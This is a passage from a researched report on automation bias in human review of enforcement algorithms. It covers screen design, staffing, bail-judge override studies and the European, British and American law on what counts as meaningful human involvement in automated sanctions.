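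The third option is to show reviewers why the classifier raised the flag, on the theory that an explanation lets people spot faulty reasoning. The evidence is mixed. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), written for the French data protection authority's digital laboratory, describes a study by Jacobs et al. (2021) in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. Clinicians who received a wrong recommendation with a short justification did worse than those who received no recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Vered et al. (2023) in which explanations did not consistently reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions and sometimes increased it.

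Explanations did help in the two studies reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected mistakes in short texts. Participants were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and less likely still with full explanations. An explanation can make the answers to these tasks easy to verify, for example by letting people add up the distances along a proposed route. A clinician can't verify a treatment by reading why the software prefers it.

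When a camera flags a driver for phone use, an outline around the driver's hand is useful because it directs the reviewer to something she can examine. A sentence such as "the object's shape and the driver's grip indicate phone use" only repeats the accusation. But the outline may also draw her attention away from evidence elsewhere in the picture, such as an open wallet on the passenger seat that matches the object in the driver's hand.

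Where the software is known to be unreliable, the operator can also withhold its advice. Spichak describes a study by Wang et al. (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in scans. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. They then studied the AI's errors and adjusted it so that it had fewer opportunities to mislead the clinicians. A camera operator could similarly have reviewers judge pictures taken in heavy rain without the software's outlines or labels.

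### Reflection machines and defeaters

Software can help reviewers challenge a recommendation instead of explaining it to them. A reflection machine prompts the user with questions, such as why the system reached its conclusion, what else could explain the evidence, and what the system may have overlooked. Haselager et al. (2024) proposed such tools for doctors. A version for benefits officers might include the question, "Could these wages come from before the claim began?" The officer would have to check the dates to answer.

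A defeater is a reason to doubt the recommendation. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) distinguish two types. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the data, such as "the speed limit changed six seconds before this photograph". A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as "the next frame shows the driver putting banknotes into the object". Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to reducing automation bias because they show the user contrary evidence. For the English speed cameras, though, an undercutting defeater would have been more useful, because nothing in the photographs contradicted the charge.

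Jovchevski and colleagues defend both tools mainly on philosophical grounds. They cite work by Grauwde et al. on face recognition for public safety, in which a conversational program asks people to examine the values behind their choices. This use is close to enforcement, but they present it as an example of the method and give no figures on how many wrong matches officers caught. They accept that both tools can become a formality, that reflection needs time, and that too many defeaters could overload users or teach them to ignore the warnings.

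The word "Verify" on every directive made no measurable difference in Skitka's flight simulator, which is a reason to take the first of these worries seriously. Asking the same question about every flag would probably work no better. Defeaters look more promising for cameras because a computer can generate many of them from data the agency already holds, such as the sign's log or a late parking payment. They should appear only when there is a specific reason for doubt. A reviewer may well read a warning that comes with 3 flags in 100, but she will soon stop reading them if they come with all 100.

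### Reasons for confirming as well as rejecting

Some agencies require a written reason only from staff who override the software. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this makes the system's output the standard against which people must defend their own judgement. The requirement also makes confirming a flag faster than rejecting one. If rejecting a flag takes 20 seconds of typing and confirming one takes 3 seconds, a reviewer can meet a target of 1,000 cases an hour only by confirming at least about 96 per cent of them.

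The agency can remove this incentive by asking reviewers for a reason whichever way they decide. Reviewers who have to type their reasons will soon paste "phone visible" into every box, so it is better to have them choose what they saw from a short list. Choosing takes the same time whether the answer leads to a fine or not. Unlike "I agree", answers such as "phone at ear" and "dark object, no screen visible" are observations that somebody else can compare with the photograph.

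The effect of accountability depends on what reviewers are accountable for. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, people made fewer commission and omission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them accountable for a different part of the task, tracking a moving target, did not reduce these errors. Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough, since Kupfer's participants chose no better after being told that the final decision was theirs.

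### Where a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer is most useful when she doesn't know the first one's answer. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, labels attributed to a human shifted people's answers as much as labels attributed to a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted a computer's. A colleague's tick next to the photograph can therefore mislead a reviewer in the same way as a classifier's score.

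In the first section's example, one reviewer rejected 42 of 49 wrong flags and let 7 through. An equally good second reviewer, judging independently, would reject 6 of those 7. In practice the two will often make the same mistakes. If five of the seven pictures show a wallet at an angle that makes it look exactly like a phone, the second reviewer can catch at most two. Adding a reviewer can also let more offenders avoid fines. If each reviewer independently rejects 5 per cent of correct flags and either can block a fine, nearly 10 per cent of the offenders flagged will not be fined.

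Barot favours two arrangements. In one, the person judges before seeing the system's suggestion. In the other, the person and the system judge separately and a third party settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer is the person's. Agudo and colleagues also want an outside auditor or a committee to have the last word on disagreements. Using a third party is sensible when the software can either flag or clear a driver. But in a queue that contains only flags, the reviewer can disagree with the software only by rejecting a flag. The third party would then re-examine only the drivers she had cleared, so her wrongly confirmed flags would go unchecked.

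RisCanvi has a similar imbalance, because a second person must validate an official's change to the rating. For fines, the second review should come after a confirmation, since only a confirmation leads to a penalty. This also takes less work when most flags are wrong. In the example, 25 cases would need a second review instead of all 67. Checking a small sample of rejections is enough to find out whether reviewers are letting too many offenders go.

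### A screen for a phone fine, before and after

The two screens below are invented. The first resembles an ordinary approval form, and the second combines the choices that have the best support.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | One cropped photograph with a red box labelled "PHONE 0.91" | Three consecutive frames with a grey outline around the driver's hands, in flagged and unflagged pictures alike |
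| Question | "Issue fine?" | "What is in the driver's hand?" |
| Answers | "Yes", or "No" with a written reason | "Phone", "Other object", "Nothing" or "Can't tell", each with one click |
| Next step | The next case | After "Phone", the frames stay visible and the reviewer selects the feature that identifies it |
| Warnings | None | Only if there is a specific reason to doubt this flag |
| Second review | A supervisor checks rejections | A second reviewer, who sees neither the score nor the first answer, checks confirmations |

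Suppose each screen shows the case of the driver with the dark leather wallet. On the first, the reviewer sees a dark rectangle already labelled as a phone, and she can move on to the next case with one click. On the second, she may still answer "Phone", but the screen then asks which feature identifies it and warns her that the software often mistakes wallets for phones when it can't detect a lit display. She looks for a display or a camera lens and finds neither. In the third frame she notices a fold along one edge, so she changes her answer to "Other object". The system keeps both answers so the agency can later check whether the warning is useful.

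If the fold weren't visible, she should choose "Can't tell", and the driver would get no fine. In Agudo and colleagues' study, a wrong rating made participants uncertain. Here, such uncertainty would at least not lead to a penalty.

Review on the new screen takes about as long as careful review on the old one, but reviewers no longer save time by confirming every flag. Suppose 1,000 flags arrive, of which 270 are correct. On the old screen, a reviewer who confirms all of them at 3 seconds each finishes in 50 minutes. One who confirms only the correct flags and rejects the other 730, at 20 seconds each, needs about 4 hours and 17 minutes. On the new screen, suppose the first question takes 6 seconds, the follow-up 15 and the second review 6. If the operator mixes in 333 unflagged pictures, and reviewers answer "Phone" to the first question 370 times and send 300 cases to a second reviewer,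 the job takes about 4 hours and 16 minutes.

Some real offenders will go unfined. If reviewers answer "Can't tell" for 20 of the 270 drivers who were holding a phone, those 20 get no fine. A sharper camera might let reviewers identify some of them without again fining drivers who were holding wallets.

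## Giving reviewers the time and authority to overrule the score

A well-designed screen is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read it, or who gets into trouble for acting on what it shows. The redesigned phone screen took about 15 seconds per flag because all the evidence was in the picture, but a benefits file takes longer. If a reviewer needs six minutes to open the wage records, read the employer's letter and compare the dates, and the system flags 4,000 claims a day, the reviews take 400 hours a day. That requires about 57 reviewers working seven hours each. To have 57 on duty every day of the year, when each works 220 days, the agency has to employ about 95.

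An agency with ten reviewers has 70 hours of review time a day, or about one minute per claim. It can still truthfully announce that a person checks every flag. But if 3,000 of the claims need one minute each and the other 1,000 need 21, claims need six minutes on average. Reviewers who spend a minute on everything will handle the simple claims properly and rush the ones in which the letter matters.

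### Three ways to find the missing time

The agency can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold so that fewer claims reach them, or respond to weaker flags with a milder automatic step than a sanction. To compare these options, suppose that 600 of the 4,000 flags are correct, and that 300 of those are among the 700 flags with the highest scores. Reviewers reject 90 per cent of wrong flags when they have six minutes per flag and 40 per cent when they have one. They confirm all the correct flags in either case.

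| Arrangement | Correct sanctions | Wrong sanctions | Share of sanctions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, all 4,000 flags, one minute each | 600 | 2,040 | 77% |
| 57 reviewers, all 4,000 flags, six minutes each | 600 | 340 | 36% |
| Ten reviewers, the top 700 flags, six minutes each | 300 | 40 | 12% |

Hiring reviewers prevents 1,700 wrong sanctions a day, but more than a third of sanctions are still wrong because the reviewers receive so many wrong flags. The higher threshold costs nothing in salaries and protects honest claimants best, but half of the frauds the system had found go unpunished.

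To recover some of those, the agency could take a milder step and send the other 3,300 claimants a request for documents. At the reply rates assumed earlier (60 per cent of honest claimants and 40 per cent of fraudulent ones), about 1,920 people would reply each day. Reading their replies at six minutes each would take another 27 reviewers, so the agency can send only as many requests as it has reviewers to handle the replies.

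The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed case could do. A benefit agency can let some small overpayments go, so it can save reviewers time by raising the threshold. A platform that receives reports of threats can't save time this way, because the reports it drops may include the one about the shovel.

### When agreeing is the safe choice

Even a reviewer with enough time may have good personal reasons to confirm a doubtful flag, such as meeting a target. Robodebt's targets rewarded volume, although Dutch parking reviewers reportedly work very fast even without a time limit. An agency that wants careful rejections should at least stop counting a case as unfinished when a reviewer sends it back for more evidence.

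Approval rules can also favour one answer. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies an American city where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Pretrial services officers may recommend departing from the algorithm's recommendation only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to recommend detaining someone the algorithm would have released. The judges who make the final decision need nobody's approval. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they overrode 54 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of those to release.

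The officers and the judges do different jobs, so the approval rule may not explain the contrast. Such a rule also doesn't always stop people from correcting the software, as the child-welfare screeners in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study showed. But it does make agreeing with the software easier than overriding it, as does requiring a written reason only for overrides.

Blame probably matters more than either. A reviewer who wrongly clears a fraudster may have to explain herself when the fraud comes to light. If she wrongly confirms a flag, the claimant appeals to a different office and she may never hear about it. Suppose the first mistake causes her 20 times as much trouble as the second. By the rule the agency uses to weigh its own costs, her safest course is to confirm any flag with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5 per cent) chance of being correct. In the earlier example, the agency needed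 a probability of 83 per cent to justify a repayment demand with a penalty.

Two studies of bail suggest that such considerations influence even judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Public scrutiny made them follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions, since the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

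The second study found that a recommendation can also protect someone who makes a lenient decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared judges' bail decisions with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests in one version of the paper that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes, but says more cautiously in another that it changed the cost of certain decisions.

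An enforcement agency could use this effect by writing a rule such as "reject the flag if the car's colour doesn't match the record", which a reviewer can cite to defend the decision if the driver turns out to be guilty. The agency should also tell reviewers when an appeal overturns a flag they confirmed, so that they hear about flags they wrongly confirmed as well as those they wrongly rejected.

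### Blaming the person nearest the machine

When a wrong sanction becomes public, the reviewer is held responsible for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this is common in automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and ran it.

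Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a headline. The operators had made the accident worse, as Elish acknowledges, but they were acting on wrong information. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

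In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief called the investigation sloppy, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

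The Detroit detective seems to deserve less sympathy than the operators at Three Mile Island. He could have looked for other evidence before the arrest, and he had strong reason to, because the tool was wrong 24 times out of 25. His leaders also made a mistake, but he is still responsible for his own. A benefits reviewer with one minute per claim is more like the plant operators. If it takes four minutes to find the employer's letter, she will miss it in most files however conscientious she is, and the person who decided to employ ten reviewers is responsible for that.

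An agency can document a shortage of reviewers before anything goes wrong. The official who sets the staffing could sign a statement that 4,000 flags a day need 57 reviewers and that the agency has ten. Before deciding whether a reviewer was careless in a wrong sanction, investigators would look at what her screen displayed, how long she had, and whether she was free to reject the flag.

### What happens when people overrule a score

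Considerable evidence suggests that reviewers with the time and freedom to overrule a score often don't use them well, contrary to what all this assumes.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American high-school students had done in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family income group and favourite subject, and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Those who could adjust it were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for those who couldn't. They changed 60 per cent of the recommendations with the largest errors and 64 per cent of the rest, and made smaller changes to the worst ones.

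The loss of accuracy is small, and the participants, mostly students, got no feedback. But one would expect this pattern from the task. The participants had the same nine facts as the model, which was furthest off when a student's result was unusual for someone with that profile. Nothing on the screen showed when this was the case, so the participants had no evidence against the model's prediction. Even so, those who could adjust the recommendations felt more confident in their predictions.

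Bail judges have more information, and most of them still do poorly. Comparing them with an algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain, so their records help show how such people behave. The researchers then estimated how many defendants would have missed a court date or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at each judge's existing release rate. Keeping that rate the same prevents a judge from looking worse merely because she prefers to release more people.

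The judges' choices led to 24 more cases of misconduct per 1,000 people released than the algorithm's would have. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random. After hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next.

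*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews other court studies, which reached different conclusions partly because they tested different tools. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7 per cent, or detention by up to 41.9 per cent. But Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that judges working alone made fewer errors than a widely used risk assessment, which was unnecessarily harsh. In the same project, a randomised trial with 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and having the tool did not significantly change their errors. Judges may therefore be a useful check on a poor algorithm even if a better one would outperform them.

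### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policies that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Many rely on people's ability to override the software, but none of those that demand "meaningful" oversight define the term. The research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. Police in London, for example, judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

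Green argues that a failed safeguard does further harm by making a bad system look acceptable. For example, a Wisconsin court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it changes nothing. If it does change sentences, he says, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so, and reminding judges of their discretion doesn't settle that question. He thinks governments should improve or abandon any algorithm that needs frequent overrides. He also thinks that before adopting any algorithm, an agency should publish evidence that both the tool and the human check work, and wait for public approval.

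His argument is strong when an agency is deciding whether to buy a system, since even the reviewers with six minutes per claim couldn't make up for a classifier that was mostly wrong. It is less helpful to someone who has already been flagged. If the agency removes the reviewer and keeps the system, she loses her best chance to have an error corrected before the penalty.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as a judge overriding a risk score based on a guess about what a defendant will do next year. A reviewer who sees that the passenger seat is empty can reject a seatbelt fine without predicting anything.

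### When the reviewer knows something the score doesn't

The judges who beat the algorithm made better use than their colleagues of information it lacked, which suggests that useful discretion depends partly on this skill. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and treated the algorithm's own data in much the same way. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also too ready to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

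Facts outside the model seem to help in other fields too. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation. The call screeners' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. At Georgia State University, where software picks out students who may need help, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that advisers had plausibly used information from outside the software to target about two-thirds of their interventions. Neither figure directly measures accuracy, and a smaller racial gap is compatible with many wrong decisions about individual families.

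In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined how parole officers in Georgia changed the level of supervision that a risk score recommended. When officers chose stricter supervision, fewer people were arrested again within three years, and when they chose lighter supervision there was no significant effect. The first result is weak evidence that officers picked the right people, because close supervision may itself prevent crime, in which case they could have achieved the same result by picking people at random. One of the two authors also works for the agency.

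### A rule for allocating authority

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between recorded data that both the judge and the algorithm can use, relevant facts that only the judge can see, and distractions such as a defendant's demeanour. A reviewer who can see relevant facts that the algorithm can't has a reason to disagree with the score. If she has only the recorded data, she can improve on the score only by interpreting the data better, and distractions may make her judgment worse.

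This suggests that reviewers should have wide discretion where they can see relevant facts that the classifier lacks, and narrow discretion where both have the same data. Even with the same photograph, though, a reviewer may recognise a wallet that the classifier doesn't. Her discretion should therefore depend on whether she can name something specific that the software missed or misread, and a feeling that a claimant's risk score is too high isn't enough.

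The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes arrangements ranging from giving people no algorithmic information to letting an algorithm's rules dictate the outcome. An agency can use different arrangements for different parts of its work.

| Decision | What the reviewer can add | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for holding a phone | Recognises the object in the driver's hand | Reject the flag alone |
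| Fraud flag after a call to the employer | A letter that explains the wages | Clear the claimant alone |
| Parking fine reviewed remotely | Can check the car, but not whether the driver was unloading | Reject the flag or send an officer |
| Live gun alert, with an officer watching | Can see the object and the people | Call off the armed response |
| Order in which staff read fraud flags | Nothing beyond the recorded data | Keep the order and report doubts to whoever maintains the model |

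Narrow discretion is suitable only for mild steps such as the last one, because a score alone can't justify a penalty.

Reviewers should also have more freedom to reject a penalty than to impose one. Suppose a reviewer rejects 200 flags and is wrong about 120 of them. If a wrong penalty costs $15,000 and a missed fraud $3,000, as in the benefits example, her rejections still prevent $1.2 million of harm and cause only $360,000. (The agency could have had the same benefit without her by not attaching penalties to such weak flags.) If she instead penalised 200 people whom the system had not flagged, and was right about 120 of them, she would cause $1.2 million of harm and prevent $360,000. A missed case can do more harm than a wrong penalty when someone could die, so a moderator should be free to act on a threat that received a low score.

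The evidence for this rule is uneven. The bail study covered 62 judges, so the 10 per cent who beat the algorithm were about six people in one city, and Angelova and colleagues say their evidence on what those judges did differently is suggestive. The weaker judges received the same kind of reports but used the extra information badly, so more information does not guarantee better decisions. The radiologists who did better with information about the patient offer firmer support, but they were making diagnoses and were not imposing penalties.

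Only Sele and Chugunova varied the authority to overrule, by letting some participants but not others change the recommendation. Their result supports narrow discretion where people and software have the same data. A test of wide discretion would give participants a relevant fact the model lacked, such as the student's last maths grade, and again let only some of them change the prediction.

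## What the law counts as a real human decision

Several laws restrict sanctions that a computer issues alone, so an agency needs to know how much a person has to do before a decision counts as human. At least one European court has asked for more than a person taking part in each decision, which a reviewer could do by clicking "confirm" a thousand times an hour.

### When a score is already a decision

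Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

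The GDPR does not cover every sanction. A separate EU directive, with its own rule on automated decisions, applies when police investigate or prosecute criminal offences. A fine for holding a phone may therefore come under different rules from a Dutch parking fine, which is legally a tax bill.

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by producing only a score and leaving the decision to somebody else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took this position after a lender turned down a woman called OQ in the court papers. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and the general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

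The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) held that Article 22 covered the score despite this. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will repay a loan. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Because the lender drew strongly on the score, producing it was itself an automated decision.

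The German court had also pointed to a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the CJEU's warning that organisations could then circumvent Article 22.

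The ruling could also apply to enforcement. Suppose a company scores benefit claims for a city, and city staff stop payment on 97 of every 100 claims that it marks as high risk. The company's score could count as the decision even though a city employee makes the final click each time. The 97 per cent rate is not conclusive, because staff may have checked every claim and found that 97 of the flags were right. It would be more informative to know what they did when a flag was wrong. The judgment concerned two separate organisations. If one agency both calculates the score and imposes the sanction, the question is whether its staff contributed anything of substance.

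### Two employees in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as a real human decision in a case about four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output. As described, this was a more thorough check than having one remote reviewer look at a parked car.

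A lower court had accepted Uber's account of the human review. The appeal court overturned that finding and held that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the staff made the decisions remotely, at an office in Kraków.

The court reached this conclusion for only three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. The fourth driver had been to a personal interview before Uber closed his account. BDK Advokati reports that the court therefore found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really been involved.

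An interview may not always be necessary. The company lost on the first three drivers largely because it could not show what its staff had done, so the two employees may have read those files with care. An interview is also not always enough, because it can be a formality. But it gives the driver a chance to supply information the software lacked, such as that a closed road caused a detour. Contact with claimants may have helped in this way in Michigan.

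A camera programme that issues 114,000 fines a year cannot interview every driver, and the regulators' guidance on Article 22 does not require it to. According to the summary of the guidance in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who can recognise a wallet and reject the flag on their own authority could meet this standard without speaking to anyone. The Polish employment advisers would have more trouble meeting it, because they had formal authority to make changes but their managers discouraged them from using it.

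### Short suspensions also count

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened when Uber temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings.

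Uber disputes much of this and plans to appeal. Sterling reports for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021.

Uber's temporary suspensions matter most for other agencies. Its systems could suspend a driver for taking what looked like a needless detour, and the driver earned nothing from the platform until the company lifted the suspension. The authority treated this as a decision with a significant effect, although it was reversible. A benefit agency that lets a score trigger a ten-day hold on payments should expect the same argument, since a claimant may depend on that payment as much as a driver depends on fares.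 The agency could have a person decide on each hold before it takes effect, or make sure that a national law authorises the automatic step and gives claimants adequate safeguards.

### What a claimant can lose when a person decides

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. In the Uber cases and a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Amsterdam court held that this right covers only decisions that fall under Article 22, which excludes those with genuine human involvement. A driver can therefore learn how the software worked if he proves that nobody really reviewed his case, but may not be able to if he had a proper interview.

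Where the right applied, the court required the companies to disclose the factors they considered and how much weight each generally carried, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies could not invoke trade secrets to withhold everything.

Metikoš prefers a broader reading, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. The Austrian data protection authority took that view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a process that was not fully automated. The broader reading seems better for someone facing a fraud finding. A claimant needs to know that the software found wages from March to produce the letter that explains them, even if an officer has also looked at the file. The final text of the EU's AI Act, which came after Metikoš wrote, adds a right to an explanation for some decisions based on high-risk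 systems, and this right applies even when a human is involved.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk, rather than restricting decisions that nobody reviews. Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable those people to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

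Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers named automation bias but not others, such as algorithm aversion.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim essential benefits. The list would normally cover a fraud score that can stop a payment, as well as software that picks wanted people out of a crowd by their faces. It does not name content moderation, parking enforcement or phone-detection cameras, although one of the entries on policing might cover the cameras, depending on how the police use the results.

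None of these duties apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agency that introduces a fraud classifier before those dates must still comply with Article 22.

For face recognition, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a remote identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate for policing and border control, which are some of the areas where it matters most.

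The second person adds little. In the earlier railway station example, one officer's agreement raised the probability of a correct match from 20 to 23 per cent, and a second officer's independent agreement would raise it to 26 per cent. The rule would help more if the second person had to check something other than the face.

### Who has to prevent the bias

The AI Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but most causes of that bias lie with the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Even if a provider designs a better screen and warns that the software often mistakes wallets for phones, it cannot stop an agency from giving ten reviewers 4,000 flags a day.

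Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should cover automation bias to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. Their reading is sensible, since a reviewer given one minute for a file that takes six hardly has the necessary support. However, Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and a court could read the duty more narrowly.

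Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will only tell people that the bias exists. Direct instructions to verify had no significant effect in Skitka's flight simulator experiment, and a line in the manual would probably work no better. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider must check whether its measures make people aware of the bias.

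If the law penalises only excessive reliance on the classifier, providers have an incentive to design screens that make reviewers distrust every alert. Those reviewers could then dismiss a real threat.

### Complaints to online platforms

The AI Act does not list content moderation as high-risk, but moderation in the EU is subject to the Digital Services Act, which places the human check later in the process. Under its Article 20, users can complain to a platform that has removed their post or closed their account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Small companies are mostly exempt.

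Software may therefore still close a first report without anyone reading it. In the Polish case about the curtains, software also closed two of the three appeals. The post dates from April 2023, a few months before the rule began to apply to Facebook. Handling appeals this way would be harder for a platform to defend now.

How much harder depends on what "under the supervision" means. It could mean that a trained person reads every complaint, or that a manager oversees software that answers thousands. The second arrangement would leave most users in the same position as the Polish complainants, because a supervisor who checks one answer in a hundred doesn't review the rest. Users who are never told why their complaint failed would also struggle to show which arrangement the platform used.

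### The British and American tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

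This test resembles the EU guidance, but failing it matters less because the British Act allows organisations to automate many more decisions. It keeps the tighter restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An agency whose human check is only symbolic can therefore often keep automating its decisions, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Agencies have less reason to add a reviewer for appearance's sake, but many people will reach a human only after they have been sanctioned, and they will have to start the process themselves.

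In the United States, people can challenge an automated sanction under the constitutional right to due process, which generally entitles them to notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes their property. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed claimants to pursue a due process case over MiDAS, Michigan's automated fraud system. They alleged that the state took their money without adequate notice or an opportunity to respond, which an examiner's approval would not have remedied.

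In a due process case, a court can ask whether the claimant received a letter they could understand and had a real chance to reply, which partly avoids the question of how much human involvement is enough. Due process is less helpful when the claimant did reply but an officer ignored their evidence in favour of the score.

### Can a court tell that an official deferred?

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) identifies several established grounds for judicial review in English law that could apply when an official relies too heavily on software. The table applies them to a benefits officer.

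| What the officer does | Possible ground of challenge |
|---|---|
| Follows the score and ignores the employer's letter | Failed to consider something relevant |
| Stops a payment using a score designed only to order the queue | Considered something irrelevant, or made an error of fact |
| Confirms every high score as a matter of course | Fettered their discretion, meaning they gave up the judgement the law asks of them |
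| Never finds out when the claimant earned the wages | Breached the duty to make sufficient inquiries |

Courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci add in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (2024) that an official who blindly follows a purchased system may have improperly delegated a power to the company that built it. They found that automation bias had not become a major concern in disputes about fair procedure in France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia or Canada. They expect more lawsuits over public-sector algorithms, with Australia's Robodebt as the clearest warning.

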